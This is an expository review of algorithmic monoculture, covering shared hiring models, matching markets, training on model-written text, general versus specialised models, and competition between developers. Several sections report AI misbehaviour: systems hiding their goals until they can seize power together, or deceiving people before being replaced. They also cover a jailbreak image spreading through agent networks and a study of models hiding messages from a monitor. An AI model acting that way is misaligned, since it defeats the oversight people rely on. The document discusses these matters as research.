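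*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) applies the argument to farms that take fertilizer advice from machine-learning models. It assumes that harm rises with the square of the farms' combined excess or shortfall. If 100 farms make independent errors that average zero, many of them cancel out. If the farms all follow one model, they apply too much or too little together, and the expected harm is 100 times as great. The paper proposes spreading farms across a mix of models that still meets a minimum standard of accuracy.

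A monoculture can also be hard to leave. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of financial markets in which people lose skill as they rely on AI. In the model, institutions find it harder to leave than to join, because the human judgement they would use instead has become worse.

Language models may make similar choices even when their users would gain from making different ones. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues with games that rewarded players for choosing differently from one another. People's choices became more varied, but language models' choices stayed as similar as before. The paper also simulates a freight market in which prices and capacity respond to the models' choices. In that market, the models agreed strongly on the first day, but how long they kept agreeing depended on the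 market's rules.

### How a more accurate algorithm can leave firms worse off

Similarity can be costly even when nothing breaks down. Kleinberg and Raghavan show this with two firms that each want to hire one person:

1. Each candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, which neither firm knows.
2. Each firm chooses a human evaluator or an algorithm to rank the candidates. The two human evaluators make independent rankings. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.
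3. The firms hire in random order. Each takes the highest candidate on its ranking who is still available.

For example, suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies the ranking's probability by a fixed factor below 1. Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse this kind of error, among others. If the factor is 0.5 for humans and 0.46 for the algorithm, humans put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the expected value of a firm's hire, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

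| Firm's method | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better using the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both therefore use it and get 61.8 each, less than the 62.1 they would each get if neither did.

The general theorem holds under two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. A firm that hires second then does better with a new, independent ranking than with the second name on its rival's list. The other condition is that a firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, since the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate unhired.

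The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human. The first condition implies that a firm whose rival uses this algorithm does better with a human. As the algorithm's accuracy increases, it reaches a point where the firm does equally well with either. The second condition implies that the firm does worse at this point than it would if both firms used humans. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm prefers it whatever its rival does, yet both do worse than they would with humans. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down all the traffic.

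The loss is often small, about 0.5% in the example above and about 4% in one of the paper's examples. In a case with three firms, each gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with humans. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans, sharing it is better. The loss also disappears under a standard theory of ranking errors in which the second name on a list is as good, on average, as the first name on a fresh ranking of the remaining candidates.

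Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could be. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that the best possible total is at most twice the total in equilibrium, for any number of firms and sources of advice. They assume that no hire has a negative value and that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

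The proof considers the people whom firms would hire in the best arrangement. If, in equilibrium, firms that choose earlier take people who make up at least half of that arrangement's value, the equilibrium is worth at least half as much as the best arrangement. If they take less than half, more than half of the value is still available when the firms' turns come. Each firm could then get at least its part of what remains by switching, alone, to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement. No firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so together the firms must already be getting at least half of the best arrangement's value.

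### What applicants gain and lose

These results count only firms' gains. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) also considers applicants, in a large market with fewer jobs than people. All firms place the same value on a given applicant, but they see only a score equal to that value plus random noise. Under monoculture, all firms see the same score, and without it, each firm produces its own. All firms set the same minimum score, and applicants take the offer they like best.

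In one of their simulations, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, noise is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and there are jobs for half the applicants. With a shared score, applicants need at least 0.5 to get a job. An applicant with value v therefore needs noise above 0.5 − v, which has probability v. Someone with a value of 0.9 has a 10% chance of getting no job, the same as the chance that someone with a value of 0.1 gets one.

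When many firms score applicants separately, nearly every applicant's highest score is close to their true value plus 0.5. Firms have to raise the minimum score to about 1, so almost everyone with a true value above 0.5 gets a job and almost nobody below it does. Together, the firms hire nearly the best possible group, even though each firm's scores are noisy. This result holds when very large errors are rare enough.

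Applicants, however, do better on average with a shared score. The same number get jobs either way, but with a shared score anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can choose their favourite. The person with a value of 0.9 has a 90% chance of working for their favourite firm with a shared score, compared with about 40% with separate scores. But they also have a 10% chance of getting no job with a shared score, compared with almost no chance with separate scores, so which system they prefer depends on how much they fear unemployment.

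Separate scores also favor people who can send many applications, because each application is another chance at a lucky score. Kim and colleagues tested this with language models' ratings of real résumés, in a simulated market of 60 applicants and 30 firms that each hired one person. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job when all firms used the same model, and about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Applicants also got jobs they liked more when all firms used the same model.

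The results for firms fitted the theory less well. Firms hired fewer of the applicants whom people had rated highest when they all shared one randomly chosen model than when they used different models. But they did best with the newest model from each of five developers. Those models make more similar judgements than randomly chosen models do, but in this test their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

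### Rejected by every employer

Kim and colleagues also simulated an earlier stage of hiring, in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got none, roughly the share expected with five or six independent firms. If all firms used the same model, 75% would get none.

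Choosing models from one developer, or the newest model from each, excluded somewhat more people than choosing models at random, but the difference was small compared with the effect of sharing one model.

The 20% does not measure error, though, because some of the people whom every model rejected may have been unsuited to the job. Even if every firm judged applicants perfectly, they would all interview the same 25% and reject the other 75%.

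In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that similar algorithms leave more people without work. Like Peng and Garg, they point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. Someone whom one firm narrowly rejects may be the next firm's top choice, because the first firm's hire is no longer available.

They accept that an interview can have some value in itself, as practice or encouragement, but argue that who gets the job matters most. In the simulation, each of the 20 firms would interview 15 of 60 applicants, for a total of 300 interviews whichever models they used. When firms use similar models, more of those interviews go to the same people.

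The argument is weaker when the number of places isn't fixed. If several banks use similar models to decide who is too risky for a loan, and they all wrongly reject the same applicant, that doesn't free up a loan for someone else. Hedden and Raghavan also note that firms competing for the same few candidates may leave some jobs unfilled.

A monoculture could still exclude more members of a particular group. If every available algorithm ranked one group or another last, a shared algorithm would put one whole group at the bottom everywhere, while algorithms with different biases might give each group a chance somewhere. If no algorithm were that biased, a shared one could not exclude a whole group, but separate ones still could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that neither system is clearly safer. Using models from different developers would help little if they all had the same bias.

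### Models that train on each other's text

Text written by models ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train new ones, and this can cause a loss of knowledge. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having more distinct models slows that loss. They compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small language models, all starting as copies of the same pre-trained model. To make the models in a group different, they divided about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text equally among them for further training.

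The models then wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the models again, and trained them on it. They followed each group for ten rounds and measured the models' perplexity on separate Wikipedia text. Perplexity is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next.

A single model did best at first because it trained on all the text, but it soon deteriorated. The group of 16 models started badly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, the group of four did best, both with Meta's OPT models and with OpenAI's GPT-2.

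The best number of models rose with the number of rounds. With OPT models of 350 million parameters instead of 125 million, it rose from 4 to 16 over ten rounds. Sixteen was the largest number tested, so a larger group might have done better. Replacing 10% of the model-written text with real text in each round slowed the deterioration, especially for the single model, but hardly changed the best number.

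The experiment doesn't show how many models the world needs, because the models were tiny and most or all of their later training text came from other models. Developers still have a great deal of human writing. Models in larger groups also trained on less text per round, which may have protected them once the text had become poor, though Hodel and West's further tests suggest that this doesn't fully explain the result.

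The experiment also made its models different by training them on separate text. Commercial models that learn from overlapping web pages may add less variety to the pool than their number suggests. If the same pattern holds at scale, it creates another externality. A developer benefits immediately from training one model on everything it can collect, while the later damage to the web's text harms everyone who trains on it.

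### Whether advanced systems would go wrong together

The forecasters who have debated homogeneity since 2020 worry about a more serious kind of shared failure. One side expects that the most capable systems at any given time will either all be aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their makers intended, or all be misaligned.

The argument is that most organisations will use copies of an existing model, because training one costs far more than running it. Rivals that train their own will imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use existing systems to help build new ones, which could carry over good or bad goals. Less careful developers may eventually build such systems too, but by then the leading systems should be far ahead.

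If this is right, people could not rely on aligned systems to keep misaligned ones in check, and much would depend on the first advanced system. There might also be no early warning, because similar systems that hid their real goals could all behave well until they were able to act together and succeed.

Critics reply that alignment may depend on tuning, which can differ between otherwise similar systems. Their opponents answer that tuning a sufficiently general system only directs it to a task and doesn't change its goals. The metaphor experiments give the critics slight support because they suggest that later training can change which answer a model gives most often, though a metaphor a model uses often is very different from a goal.

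Critics also expect warnings even if the systems have similar goals. A system might try to deceive people before it is good at deception, or act too early because its developer is about to replace it. Researchers might also expose deception in a laboratory.

Supporters of the original argument compare misaligned systems to a mutinous crew that stays quiet until it is strong enough to win. By this reasoning, the first open attempt to seize power could succeed even if the systems' abilities had grown gradually. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a warning. Some critics include laboratory findings and small deceptions, while others count only serious harm in actual use. Small warnings could well come first, but they might not make governments and companies much more careful.

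### Attacks that spread

AI systems can fail in correlated ways without having hidden goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if most AI agents run on a few similar models, they will share biases, security weaknesses and ways of failing. An agent that passes every test when tested alone can still contribute to a failure across the network.

The report cites an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which one specially made image spread through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The image made an agent ignore its safety training and pass the image on during ordinary exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, reaching a million would take about 20 steps. An agent running a different model could stop the image from spreading, unless the image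 worked on that model too.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends using a variety of models, watching for agents that behave alike, and introducing new models and updates gradually. Gradual release helps even when everyone uses the same model. If an update reaches 1% of users first and fails, the other 99% can keep the old version.

### What similarity makes easier

Similarity also has benefits. If ten hospitals run copies of one model and engineers discover that it misreads scans from a certain machine, one correction fixes the fault in all ten. A safety agency with 1,000 hours for testing can spend them all on that model, but would have only 100 hours for each of ten different models. Standards are also easier to write for systems that behave alike.

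Near-copies provide only some of these benefits. A test that exposes a fault in one will probably expose it in another, but each developer still has to correct its own model. Hospitals that use near-copies from ten developers may therefore be nearly as likely to fail together as hospitals that share one model, and need ten corrections afterwards instead of one.

Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that when every firm uses one algorithm, investigators can trace a discriminatory hiring pattern to that algorithm's rankings. With many algorithms, the pattern also depends on how they interact and on which firm hires first.

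They also suggest combining many different algorithms into one that every firm uses. The combined algorithm could match or improve on the accuracy of separate ones, but they are unsure whether the idea is practical. Firms would have to share algorithms they may prefer to keep private, and a fault in the combined algorithm would still affect them all.

Similar agents may also find it easier to coordinate and bargain. Some forecasters expect this to make destructive conflicts between advanced AI systems less likely. Critics point out that people are very alike and still fail to cooperate. Even exact copies can have opposing aims if one acts for a buyer and the other for a seller.

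Easier coordination can also harm outsiders, for instance if sellers' agents keep prices high together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a study by Motwani and colleagues in which one model tried to hide a message for another in ordinary-looking text while a third model monitored them. GPT-4 passed the message undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Success rates rose significantly when the two communicating models shared background knowledge that the third lacked.

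## Whether general models displace specialised ones

People specialise because they learn slowly, can't copy a skill directly from someone else, and have limited time. A surgeon trains for many years, the next surgeon has to start from the beginning, and hours either spends operating can't be spent practising law. Developers can copy everything a model has learned, so these reasons apply only partly to AI.

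### Which human limits apply to AI

A hospital chain that needs 1,000 surgeons has to find 1,000 people who have each spent years in training. Training a model is also slow and expensive, but the developer only has to do it once. A firm that needs 1,000 instances can then start them all from the same weights, with the same skills.

A person who spends ten years on law can't spend those years on programming, whereas one model can learn both and switch between them from one request to the next. An hour of computing used for contracts is still unavailable for code, but this limits how much work gets done and doesn't determine which model does it.

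El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, recall Adam Smith's pin factory, which divided pin-making into eighteen operations. Output rose partly because workers lost less time switching between tasks and partly because each task was simpler. A model loses little time when it switches tasks, but simpler tasks can still matter because a smaller and cheaper model may be able to do them.

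### A gains-from-trade example

Suppose model A can do 10 coding tasks or 10 legal tasks in an hour of computing, while model B can do 4 coding tasks or 8 legal ones. A is better at both. But A gives up one legal task for each coding task and B gives up two, so B has a comparative advantage in law. The table compares ways to use two hours of computing.

| Use of the two hours | Coding tasks | Legal tasks |
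|---|---|---|
| A and B each split their hour evenly | 7 | 9 |
| A codes for 48 minutes and does legal work for 12, B does only legal work | 8 | 10 |
| Two copies of A code for 48 minutes in total and do legal work for the rest | 8 | 12 |

Specialising adds one task of each kind. If A and B have different owners, A's owner could trade 2.5 coding tasks for 3.5 legal ones. Each owner would then have half a task more of each kind than when the models split their time evenly.

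The last row shows the output if B's owner can copy A onto B's hardware for free. The two copies of A do as much coding as A and B did together, and two more legal tasks, so nobody needs B. A weaker producer gets work through comparative advantage only while the stronger one is in limited supply. Once anyone can copy A, the scarce resource is computing power, and B is worth running only if it does more with that power than A would.

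B could still win work by being cheaper. It does 80% as many legal tasks per hour as A, so it wins the legal work if an hour of B costs less than 80% as much as an hour of A. For coding, the limit is 40%. If B's hourly cost is between 40% and 80% of A's, B does the legal work and A does the coding. A true specialist that did 15 legal tasks an hour would win the legal work at up to one and a half times A's hourly cost, even if it couldn't write code.

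These costs include whatever the developer charges for the model, so B can still compete if A's price is high. A may also be too big to run on the hardware B uses. A model with 50 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 100 gigabytes, far more than a phone's memory can hold.

### The case for one general model

The online essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that advanced AI will tend towards a single general system, whose parts will have no more need to trade than the two halves of a brain. The argument has four main premises:

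1. Scale beats specialist tricks. Developers keep announcing specialised systems that beat the leading general models at something, such as medical diagnosis, and within months a new general model does better.
2. Innovations spread. Leading developers train on much the same data and soon adopt each other's methods, so the leading general models are the best at nearly everything.
3. Pooling pays. A developer gets more from putting its data and computing power into one large model than from dividing them among many.
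4. Models can share skills directly. A model that has mastered contract law can pass on the relevant weights, much as one copies a file.

People need markets and contracts largely because they learn slowly and pass on knowledge imperfectly. The essay argues that if AI systems can pool everything they learn, they won't need to stay separate enough to trade with each other.

The claim that leading models are best at nearly everything fits the finding that a single dimension accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores. But those benchmarks were made for general models, so they leave out many tasks that specialised models do. The essay mentions the board game Go as an exception.

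A result in statistics called Stein's paradox gives some support for pooling. Suppose someone measures k unrelated quantities, where k is at least three, and each measurement has a random error with a variance of 1. The obvious method is to estimate each quantity by its own measurement. Multiplying every measurement by

1 − (k − 2)/S

where S is the sum of the squared measurements, gives a lower total squared error on average, whatever the true values are. With ten quantities, separate estimates have an expected total squared error of 10. Pooling lowers it to 2 if all the true values are zero, and by less if they are far from zero.

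However, the guarantee covers only the total. The estimate of one unusual quantity can get worse while the others improve, so a user who cares about a single task can't rely on the guarantee. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the paradox ignores the cost of computing and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from.

The premise about sharing skills is the weakest. A developer can copy a whole model exactly, but two separately trained models don't store the same skill in the same weights, so copying a few weights from one to the other would not normally transfer the skill. Distillation can transfer it, but requires more training. A commenter on the essay compares the problem to reusing code from another program. The code is easy to copy, but adapting it to the new program takes a lot of work, and it may contain something harmful.

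### Instances that know different things

Other commenters object that even a general model needs context, meaning information about its job. They argue that users turn one model into many specialists by giving its instances different context. The essay's author replies that telling a model which job to do is different from giving it the experience to do it, and that one model could have both a lawyer's and a programmer's experience and use whichever it needs.

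The author also expects a particular job to require little context. Most people become competent in a new job within six months to three years, and they spend part of that time learning general skills that a model would already have.

How easily instances could share what they learn at work depends on how they store it. If they store it as text, another instance can read it, but only until its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) is full. If a window holds a million tokens and the text from each job takes up 200,000, an instance has room for five jobs. If learning changes each instance's weights, the instances become different from one another. A developer could clone the one that has learned the most, but would lose what the others had learned.

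Some information also has to stay private. A law firm that gives an instance its clients' files won't let a rival's instance read them, however easy sharing becomes. This is a good reason to expect many separate, specialised instances, but a much weaker reason to expect specialised models, because the instances could all run on the same general model.

One commenter thinks the outcome depends mainly on whether the economy produces important new context faster than a single model can absorb it, and expects that it will. The author replies that someone could have predicted the same thing five years earlier, and that general models have since become the best at nearly everything.

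### One shared base, many versions

In 2019, Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* described general intelligence as a collection of AI services. Some readers pictured companies training a separate model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks cheapest to automate. This approach could make sense while training budgets were small, but it becomes wasteful when every model needs an enormous amount of computing.

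A later revision of this picture replaces the separate models with one base model that developers adapt to each task. In its hypothetical example, training a model from scratch costs $1 trillion per task, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The two approaches cost the same for one task, but for ten tasks the separate models cost $10 trillion and the general model costs $1.009 trillion.

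The revised picture still includes specialised models, because a general model is expensive to run. Once developers have adapted a general model to a single task, they can compress it by removing capacity that the task doesn't need. A model that does a chief executive's job may need too much breadth for compression to be worthwhile, but a translation model can probably be much smaller. Developers would therefore share the cost of training a general model, then specialise it to reduce running costs.

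### When a small specialised model pays

The cost of running a language model rises roughly with the number of weights it uses for each token. A small model can therefore be much cheaper per task, but someone has to build it, and it may make more mistakes. It saves money if

N(c_g − c_s − eL) > F

where N is the number of tasks, c_g and c_s are the costs per task of the general and specialised models, e is the specialist's extra error rate, L is the cost of an error, and F is the cost of building and maintaining the specialist.

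Suppose an insurer sorts 10 million letters a year. The general model costs 1 cent per letter, while the specialised model costs 0.1 cents per letter plus $50,000 a year to build and maintain.

| Case | Saving on 10 million letters | After paying for the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Both models equally accurate | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| Specialist makes 5 more errors per 1,000 letters, at $1 each | $40,000 | −$10,000 |
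| Equally accurate, but the general model's price halves | $40,000 | −$10,000 |
| Equally accurate, but only 1 million letters | $9,000 | −$41,000 |

Small specialised models are therefore most attractive for simple tasks that a firm repeats millions of times. Even a small loss of accuracy can wipe out the savings, and so can a fall in the price of general models, which a firm may not foresee when it builds a specialised one.

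Small models can also be general. A firm could use one for simple tasks, much as the search team in *Dr. MAS* used smaller models for its easier roles. A specialised model then has to beat this cheaper alternative as well as the best general model.

### Security, testing and the meaning of "specialised"

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that specialised systems can be preferable even when a general one performs well, partly because they are easier to secure. Developers can protect private training data by adding a little noise to every weight, but this gets harder to do well as the number of weights grows. They can defend against deliberately harmful data by removing outliers, but the more weights a model has, and the more varied its data, the harder it is to tell harmful examples from unusual but harmless ones. A long context window also gives attackers more room for text that overrides a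 model's safety training.

Their other main reason is that separate components are easier to test and control. A bank could use one component to read invoices, another to approve payments and a third to transfer the money, and give each only the access it needs. An attacker who took over the invoice reader could not then transfer money directly. The attacker might still pass a false invoice to the next component, so each component has to check what it receives.

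They also appeal to comparative advantage, noting that Ricardo applied it to countries as well as people. But a firm can often copy a better model onto its own hardware, whereas England could not copy Portugal's vineyards. As the example with A and B shows, the argument is much weaker when copying is possible.

Whether general models displace specialised ones also depends on what "specialised" means. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system specialised if it offers outsiders only a few well-defined services, however complex it is inside. A general model that a bank restricts to reading invoices would count. Their case for separate components is therefore compatible with one general model running all of them, but their security argument is not, because a weakness in the shared weights would affect every component.

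They acknowledge that some tasks, such as translation and drafting emails, are very hard to specify precisely. They also warn that a tool adapted too closely to one setting may fail in another.

### BloombergGPT and the models that followed

In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg built a 50-billion-parameter language model for finance, trained on general text and on financial documents the company had collected over forty years. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that the model did far better than existing models on financial tasks, and argues that general models can't replace specialised ones.

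Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared it with GPT-4 and with small models that other researchers had trained for a single task. The scores, which run from 0 to 100, are accuracy for the questions and, for the other tasks, an average that penalises both missed and wrong labels.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the task |
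|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether financial news is positive or negative | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judge the tone of news and posts about a given subject | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classify headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Find names of people, places and organisations | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Identify how two named things are related | – | 47 | 56 |
| Answer a series of questions about financial reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

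GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks that both attempted. BloombergGPT beat older general models on the same four tasks, which suggests that its financial training helped. But GPT-4 gained more from other improvements, and Li and colleagues suggest that its size may be the reason. In Bloomberg's case, the result supports the premise that scale beats specialist data.

The smallest models did better than that premise suggests. A version of BERT trained on headlines beat GPT-4 by 9 points. Even the larger standard BERT has only 340 million parameters, less than 1% of BloombergGPT's total. The small models did best on labelling tasks and lost clearly on questions that required calculation. Narrow training also made them fragile. The program that found names in financial agreements scored 83 after training on similar agreements, but only 17 after training on general news.

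These results are out of date, since far stronger models have replaced GPT-4. They show how quickly a general model could overtake a large and expensive specialised one, but a firm can't use them to judge whether a small specialised model is still better at sorting headlines.

### Protein design

General models have since entered fields where they once offered specialised models little competition. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test.

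Of the 322 GPT-6 protein designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. The two figures come from separate experiments, and success depends heavily on the target. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, one target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for one.

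Computer tests compared the models more directly. On MotifBench, which requires a model to build a protein around a given fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The unreleased model succeeded 18.9% of the time at producing a given overall fold, compared with 17.1% for the specialist Proteina. GPT-6.2 scored 93% at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, compared with 50% for DiffDock-L. Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence remained a weakness. OpenAI cautions that the models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks.

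The general models could already match or beat specialised models at several steps, but the first laboratory test still relied on specialised models for others. A general model may displace the specialised model that used to propose designs while increasing the use of those that check them. In that case, the general model and the checking models are complements.

Specialised models can also benefit from scale. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, an earlier model the company trained for work on proteins. Larger versions trained on more data improved predictably, much as general language models do. A fair test of whether generality helps would therefore compare specialised and general models trained on similar budgets, which none of these comparisons did.

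### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center has used a specialised Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts since 2025 (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). The model finds patterns in atmospheric data and thousands of past storms, whereas traditional models solve physical equations. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model provides up to an extra day of warning.

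It is particularly good at predicting a storm's path. By early September 2026, its five-day errors for the season were up to 30% smaller than those of the center's official forecasts, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). In October, it correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted Louisiana.

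Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as the official ones over the season, and worse for Isaias. The most accurate strength forecasts came from a method that combines several models and corrects their biases. The center's forecasters also blend models, and they change their predictions more gradually than the models do, since evacuations are hard to reverse. A specialist can therefore be the best single model for one part of a job without displacing the others.

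Specialising doesn't guarantee good results. A rival AI model from the European weather centre predicted storms' paths well in 2025, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than assuming typical values from past storms. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that cut those errors by two-thirds in tests on the 2025 storms.

The hurricane model is a clear exception to the claim that general language models do nearly everything best. But it has mainly been compared with other weather models, so its success doesn't show how well a general model could forecast if a developer trained it on the same data. A general model may not need that training, because Google DeepMind is releasing the hurricane model openly. An AI agent with suitable hardware could run it as a tool and explain the forecast to a local official.

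## Whether competition makes developers specialise

Even if one general model can do nearly any job, developers may earn more by making their models different from one another. Rivals gain from offering similar products when each wants the largest share of the same customers, but from offering different ones when similarity would start a price war.

### Why rivals crowd together or move apart

Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, imagined two shops on a street with customers spread evenly along it. Each customer buys from the shop where the price plus the cost of the trip is lower. Distance can also represent a difference in taste, as when one merchant sells sweeter cider than another. For AI models, the street could represent the answer length users prefer, from 0 for the briefest to 100 for the longest.

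Suppose users' preferences are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100, and two developers charge the same price for models at 25 and 75. Each user picks the nearest model, so each developer gets half the users. If the second developer moves its model to 26, it gets everyone above 25.5, or nearly three-quarters of the users. The first then gains by moving to 27, and so on until both are at 50. They again split the users equally, but the average user's distance from the nearest model has doubled from 12.5 to 25.

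Hotelling concluded that the shops would still crowd together if they also chose their prices. He thought this helped explain why shoes, churches and political parties were too much alike. He accepted that shops have less reason to move towards the centre when distant customers buy less, because a shop loses sales when it moves away from customers. He still expected too little variety.

Fifty years later, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, found an error in Hotelling's argument about prices. Suppose the street has 100 customers, goods cost nothing to make, a trip costs 1 per unit of distance, and the shops are at 40 and 60. By Hotelling's formula, each shop charges 100, sells to 50 customers and earns 5,000. But the first shop could cut its price to just under 80. Because the trip between the shops costs only 20, every customer would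 then buy from the first shop, which would earn nearly 8,000. The second shop could respond in the same way, and prices would never settle. For shops equally far from the centre, Hotelling's prices are stable only if the shops are at least half the street apart.

They then assumed that the cost of a trip rises with the square of the distance, so customers mind a large mismatch much more than a small one. Stable prices now exist wherever the shops are, and each shop earns more by moving away from its rival. If a trip costs 0.01 times the squared distance, shops at 25 and 75 each charge 50 and earn 2,500. If the first moves to 0, it keeps about 46 of its 50 customers but can charge about 69, because it competes less directly with the second, and its profit rises to about 3,150. The shops end up at opposite ends of the street, where the average customer is 25 from the nearest shop, the same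 as when both were in the centre.

Competition can therefore make models too similar or too different, depending on how much price matters. Developers have a reason to build similar models when a leaderboard ignores price, and to differentiate them when customers compare prices closely. However, a street is a poor analogy for capabilities such as coding and translation, because a model can get better at one without getting worse at the other. It fits traits such as answer length better, since a model's usual answers can't be both short and long.

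### A contest over capabilities

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* analyses a game in which developers divide their investment among several capabilities. A production function turns each developer's investment into capabilities, and a developer with a higher capability than its rival is more likely to win a comparison that tests it. With two developers, each one's payoff is

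payoff = Σₖ wₖ σ(θₖ − θ′ₖ) − cost of total investment

Here θₖ is the developer's level in capability k, θ′ₖ is its rival's, and wₖ is the weight of k in the evaluation. The function σ turns the difference in levels into a probability of winning, which is 50% when the levels are equal. With more than two developers, each developer's win rate is the average of its win rates against all the others.

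If all the developers have the same production function, the game has an equilibrium in which they build identical models. If two developers' functions differ only slightly, their capability profiles also differ only slightly, provided that small changes in costs don't cause large changes in investment. The researchers measure the similarity of two profiles by their cosine, which is 1 if the capabilities are in the same proportions and 0 if the models have no capability in common.

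Differences in cost can keep developers' capability profiles from converging. In the paper's main example, two developers compete on two equally weighted capabilities. A developer's level in each capability equals its productivity in that capability multiplied by ln(1 + investment), so returns diminish. Each unit of investment costs 1/18. One developer has a productivity of 1 in the first capability and 1/4 in the second, and the other has the reverse.

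In equilibrium, each developer invests one unit in its strength and nothing in its weakness. It wins two-thirds of comparisons in its strength and one-third in its weakness. Neither gains by changing its investment, as one can check by multiplying the capability's weight, the slope of σ at the current difference in levels, and the rate at which more investment raises the level:

gain from more investment in the strength: ½ × 2/9 × ½ = 1/18

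gain from a first investment in the weakness: ½ × 2/9 × ¼ = 1/36

The first gain exactly equals the cost, so the developer stops there. The second is only half the cost, so it never starts.

The developers would specialise even with a less than fourfold advantage. The next table shows the solutions to the same game for smaller advantages, keeping each developer's productivity in its strength at 1.

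| Advantage in the strength | Investment in the strength | Investment in the weakness | Similarity of profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 times as productive | 1.21 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 times | 1.11 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 2 times or more | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Cheaper investment makes complete specialisation harder to sustain. If each unit cost a quarter as much, a developer that specialised completely would invest four units in its strength. Its returns there would be so low that it would also invest in its weakness, unless it was at least five times as productive in its strength. With the original fourfold advantage, each developer would put about 4.1 units into its strength and 0.3 into its weakness. As progress gets cheaper, developers may therefore broaden their models even if their relative skills stay the same.

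Developers with very different costs can also end up with almost identical profiles, because cost differences keep profiles apart only if they make different capabilities cheaper to improve. In another of the paper's examples, each developer can make two kinds of investment, and the kind that most improves the second capability differs between them. The evaluation gives that capability 65% of the weight, so each developer puts everything into the kind that improves it most, and their profiles have a similarity of 0.99999. In practice, one company might improve its model's coding by paying programmers for examples, and another by having its model practise on problems that a program can check, but both models would be good mainly at coding.

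How evaluators combine scores also affects developers' choices. The paper cites a result by Donahue and Raghavan that ordinary win rates can encourage developers to build similar models, while some weighted win rates can encourage specialisation. Suppose a new model faces two rivals on ten kinds of task. If it comes second on all ten, it wins half its comparisons. If it comes first on two and last on eight, it wins only a fifth. But users who choose the best model for each task would never use the first version, and would use the second for two of the ten kinds of task.

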